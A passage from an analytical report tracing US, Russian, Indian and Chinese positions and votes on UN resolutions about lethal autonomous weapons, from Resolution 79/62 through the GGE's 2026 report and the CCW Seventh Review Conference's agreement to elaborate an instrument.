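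On this view, the talks in New York had no "added value" and could make it harder for the GGE to bring positions closer. Russia said the sponsors' real aim was to launch a parallel track under the pretext of inclusivity. It did not trust their intentions, so the promise of "full complementarity" did not resolve its objection.

Russia also had objections that had nothing to do with the forum:

- The draft switched between "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems", which might create legal uncertainty and complicate the GGE's search for a common characterisation.
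- It dwelt on dangers, although in Russia's view such weapons could outperform human operators and reduce errors.
- It gave unwarranted weight to human rights and ethics, which Russia did not accept as a sufficient basis for banning particular weapons.
- International law already applied in full and did not need adapting. Russia opposed "artificial" prohibitions and deadlines.

The US makes similar arguments about the benefits of autonomy and the adequacy of existing law, though it does not permanently rule out a treaty. Russia was less consistent about existing law than its statement suggests. Acheson points out that Russia called it unacceptable for states merely to reaffirm existing legal norms in a dispute over weapons in space at the same session.

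India's objection was narrower. According to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster 79 UNGA First Committee* (2024), India believed that the GGE was already addressing "the full range of challenges and concerns" in a comprehensive and inclusive way. Operative paragraph 6, which India supported, uses nearly the same language. On that view, consultations elsewhere were redundant, and India abstained on paragraphs 7 and 9.

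On the two most politically sensitive questions, India voted to note the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty but abstained on convening the talks, while the US did the reverse. India was also the only state to vote against the paragraphs on the application of international law and on risks to security, so it probably abstained on the whole draft for reasons beyond the choice of forum.

Reaching Critical Will records that China also explained its vote, but does not give the text. China abstained on every contested paragraph, including bland ones that nobody voted against, which looks more like keeping its distance from the whole exercise than objecting to particular wording. Its 2023 objections to the terminology and the forum could also apply to the new text, but whether China repeated them would need to be checked in the verbatim record.

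At the same session, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a separate resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2. Russia voted against this draft too, but China and India neither opposed it nor abstained. Both could apparently accept a UN consultation on military AI that left autonomous weapons to the talks in Geneva.

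These governments agreed that the GGE should lead, but their votes on L.77 also depended on how they expected two days of talks in New York to affect it. The US accepted the limits in the text, while Russia expected the sponsors to push beyond them. Russia's suspicion had some basis, since Stop Killer Robots said publicly that it hoped states would use the talks to "build strong foundations for treaty negotiations", and the Assembly would be free to return to the subject in 2025.

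## US votes and positions after 79/62, from May 2025 to November 2026

A year after voting for Resolution 79/62, the United States voted against the Assembly's next resolution on autonomous weapons. It kept working in the CCW, where in 2026 it pushed for a weaker expert report and then proposed a non-binding instrument in place of a treaty.

### The New York consultations of May 2025

The talks that the Assembly had ordered in 2024 took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Ninety-six states attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, spoke at the opening.

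Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists a US speaker in the discussion that followed a briefing by the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. It lists none in the sessions on law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology or ethics. This fits the American view that the GGE was the forum that mattered, but it is weak evidence of that view, since Canada and Germany also spoke only after the chair's briefing.

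A list of speakers does not show what the US delegate said about the GGE or a treaty. Six months later, the US told the First Committee, without explaining why, that the consultations it had voted for in 2024 "were not helpful".

### The no vote on Resolution 80/57

Austria and 30 co-sponsors submitted the 2025 draft, known as L.41. The First Committee approved it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as Resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

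The roll call in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) confirms that the US had moved from yes to no. Belarus, Burundi, North Korea and Russia also voted no, as did Israel, which had abstained in 2024. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Eight states that had abstained in 2024, including India and Ukraine, neither abstained nor voted no this time.

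The US explained its opposition on 4 November, two days before the Committee voted on L.41, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). It said it opposed the resolution because it strongly supported the GGE and wanted a consensus outcome in 2026. It was "deeply concerned" about preambular paragraph 7 and operative paragraph 3, whose language "does not reflect what has been agreed to in the CCW". It also objected that the draft endorsed the New York consultations and would bring the subject back to the Assembly in 2026, before anyone knew the result of the CCW review conference.

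In operative paragraph 3, the Assembly called on the High Contracting Parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The US was right that the 2023 mandate does not mention negotiations. But in its 2024 submission the US said the mandate pointed towards producing an instrument, and in its 2025 statement it looked forward to "further deliberations and consensus" on one. The difference between deliberating on an instrument and negotiating one is small unless "negotiations" implies a treaty, as the US apparently thought it did.

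Russia made the same three complaints in its statement at that meeting. It called the wording of operative paragraph 3 "absolutely unacceptable", saw no added value in the consultations and opposed putting the item on the next agenda. In 2023 and 2024 the US had accepted limited work in New York that Russia considered harmful to the work in Geneva. By November 2025 the US largely agreed with Russia on that question, though it did not repeat Russia's objections to ethics or human rights law.

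### Did the text change, or the government?

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, seven weeks after the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62. Both the text and the US government changed between the two votes. One way to separate the effects of these changes is to compare US objections in 2025 with its votes on similar material in committee a year earlier.

| US objection in 2025 | Nearest equivalent in the 2024 draft | US committee vote in 2024 |
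|---|---|---|
| Language looking towards future negotiations | A preambular paragraph noting the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | Abstained |
| Endorsement of the New York consultations | Five paragraphs setting up the consultations | Yes to all five |
| Return of the subject to the Assembly next year | The same request | Yes |

Only the language on negotiations was both new and contrary to an established US position. The United States had declined to support even a neutral mention of a treaty in 2024, so it had good reason to oppose operative paragraph 3 in 2025. It could have voted against that paragraph and for the resolution as a whole.

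In other respects the new resolution was more limited than the old one. The Assembly did not order more consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", which disappointed Stop Killer Robots. If the US had mainly feared a parallel process in New York, the 2025 text should have been easier to accept. The US could reply that any Assembly resolution had become riskier because the GGE was entering its last year.

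Britain spoke on L.41 for 15 states, including all six US partners in the Draft Articles. They insisted that any future negotiations take place within the CCW and not prejudge the nature of the outcome. Although these positions were close to the American reservations, none of the 15 voted against the resolution in the Assembly. Poland and Türkiye abstained.

Reaching Critical Will gives the totals for separate votes on 11 paragraphs. The language on negotiations drew the most opposition, with a committee vote of 135 to 5 and 13 abstentions. Only one state voted against preambular paragraph 12, which mentioned the New York consultations. Russia had said it would abstain on that paragraph, so the US is an obvious candidate for the single no vote, but the totals do not show which state cast it.

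Other votes that session support the explanation that the government had changed. The Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the US, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia against. The resolution's main practical step was to convene informal exchanges in Geneva. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It saw the resolution as the possible start of a global regime that would constrain American forces, and said it welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN.

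That objection was to the UN's role, so better drafting was unlikely to resolve it. The US acted on it the following year. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the US did not attend the exchange on 15–17 June.

The US also changed its vote on the annual resolution on the treaty banning cluster munitions. It told the Committee that, "after years of abstaining", it had voted no because the text criticised states that had withdrawn. It made the same complaint about the resolution on the treaty banning anti-personnel mines but did not vote against it in the Assembly, where Russia cast the only no vote. Even under the new administration, the US did not vote against every resolution whose wording it opposed.

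Some of the other US no votes that session are much less informative, because they reflect older disputes or interests that the US shared with other nuclear-armed states. The US opposed two resolutions on weapons in space because of a draft treaty that China and Russia had first introduced in 2008. It also joined Britain, France and Russia in voting against a text on AI in nuclear command systems.

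The new language on negotiations probably explains why the US had a specific complaint about L.41, but the change of government better explains why that complaint led to a vote against the whole resolution. The administration was still willing to work on an instrument in the CCW, where nobody could adopt a text without US consent. It told the Committee that it was "proud to strongly support" the convention.

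### The GGE's final report, September 2026

In den Bosch had been developing the GGE's elements since 2024 through a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number of countries holding this view at more than 70 on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the session, including 70 of the treaty's 128 High Contracting Parties. Those 70 were a majority, but under the consensus rule a majority could not start negotiations.

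The GGE's final session, scheduled for 31 August to 4 September 2026, ended in the early hours of 5 September. On 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that most countries supported the draft but that the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The Reuters report cited unnamed diplomats, and the US mission did not immediately comment. A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington favoured something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Russia, India and Türkiye supported that position. If the diplomat was right, part of the hardening came more than a year after the change of government.

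The US also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft, two diplomats said. One of them took this as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus. That is a fair reading, since the US could have made the session fail just by withholding its consent. The approaches also show that the US cared about the wording of a non-binding report, presumably because negotiators might later use it as their starting point.

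The session did produce an agreed text. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement on 5 September. Human Rights Watch describes three main elements:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems;
- a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment;
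- restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law.

The characterisation addressed which weapons the talks covered, a question that had caused difficulty for years. The phrase "control and judgment" combined "control", the word treaty supporters preferred, with "judgment", the word used in US policy. The restrictions were closer to the US approach because they tied limits on weapons to existing law.

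According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and other states weakened the report by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version lost its references to:

- the design and development of weapons;
- international law beyond humanitarian law;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Human Rights Watch does not attribute each deletion to a particular government, and some match Russia's record better than America's. Russia told the First Committee in 2025 that human rights law did not belong in the discussion and that it opposed "subjective" ethical requirements. The US voted in committee in 2024 for a paragraph affirming that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons.

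Deleting design and development would also be hard to reconcile with the Draft Articles, in which the US and its partners proposed duties for developers and prohibitions on designing certain weapons. If the US did ask for the deletion, it was retreating from its own 2023 proposal. The deletion matters because rules about design can stop a military from building an uncontrollable weapon, whereas rules about use apply only once the military has it.

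Dropping predictability from the text removed a possible basis for a ban on unpredictable weapons, one of the Red Cross's central proposals. A requirement to comply with humanitarian law still gives commanders a reason to care about predictability, but it lets each government decide how much is enough. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The October 2026 resolution

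The First Committee approved a fourth resolution on autonomous weapons between the GGE's report and the review conference. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states voted in favour. That was seven more than in the committee's 2025 vote.

That total does not show how the US voted. Some governments miss these votes each year, so support could have risen by seven with the US still opposed. A second no vote would fit the US complaint that the Assembly should not return to the subject while CCW work was unfinished, but the Committee's roll call is needed to confirm it. The Assembly adopted the previous two resolutions in early December, so its own roll call on this one was due around early December 2026.

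### The US proposal for the review conference

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a working paper dated 4 November (CCW/CONF.VII/WP.2), the US had proposed five more years of work by the GGE to develop a non-binding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the paper and confirms this proposal.

The US argued that states could adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty and update them more easily as technology and military practice changed. It said such rules would also avoid creating separate legal regimes for countries that ratified a treaty and countries that did not. It also said that nobody had established that autonomous weapons were inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, or that they needed new prohibitions. The US repeated its humanitarian argument that autonomous functions can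 reduce the risk to civilians, and said that hampering responsible innovation would defeat the purposes of the CCW.

The argument about speed fits poorly with the timetable. Five more years would have taken the work to late 2031, 17 years after the CCW first discussed the subject. Non-binding rules are easier to revise, but they are also easier for a government to set aside.

The point about separate legal regimes is accurate, but it also applies to every protocol of the CCW, since each binds only the states that accept it. The US belongs to the CCW and says it supports it. The claim about inherently indiscriminate weapons answers those who want to ban the whole category, but it is a weaker reply to narrower proposals. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, for example, had asked for prohibitions on weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict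 or control.

### What the conference decided

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that 130 countries supported a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed one. During the conference, the group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a lower count. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the number of supporters at around 100 and names the US, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

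The talks were due to end on Friday, 20 November, but ran until after 4 a.m. the next day. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent hours that night on a few words. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, announced that the 128 parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on these weapons over the next two years.

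Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The US had raised a similar objection to L.41 a year before, but Thöni did not name the countries. The agreement also left open whether the instrument would bind the states that joined it.

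| Issue | US position before the conference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | The CCW | The CCW |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus |
| Legal form | Non-binding | Left open |
| Length of the work | Five years | Two years |
| New prohibitions | No established need | Still to be settled |

The US kept the work in its preferred forum and avoided a commitment to negotiate a treaty. It did not get the parties to rule out a treaty, and it got less than half the time it had proposed. Thöni expected the next stage to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could regulate. Although this is a two-tier structure, the US could accept it in principle because its own Draft Articles used prohibitions to restate existing law.

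The wording also went further than the 2023 mandate, under which the GGE worked on "elements" of an instrument. The parties now undertook to elaborate the instrument itself. This was progress for treaty supporters, but the US, like any other party, can still block a binding protocol at the end of the two years, and governments that want one can refuse a weak declaration. Deadlock would do the US less legal harm, since it regards existing law as sufficient. But it would strengthen the case for moving the work to a forum without a veto, which Washington has opposed since 2023.

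Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it failed to set out a clear path to a binding instrument. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing" and warned that the technology was "racing ahead". A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

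Before the conference, the Red Cross had also called for strong, legally binding rules. The parties did not promise binding rules or the ban it proposed on autonomous weapons that target people, but they could still discuss both during the two years.

Neither the Reuters nor the AFP report on the outcome includes a US comment. The working paper of 4 November comes closest to a reply. It answers the charge that delay endangers civilians by arguing that premature restrictions could too, if they kept militaries from using more accurate weapons. The critics are warning about weapons that armies already use, and two more years of talks will not by themselves limit those weapons.
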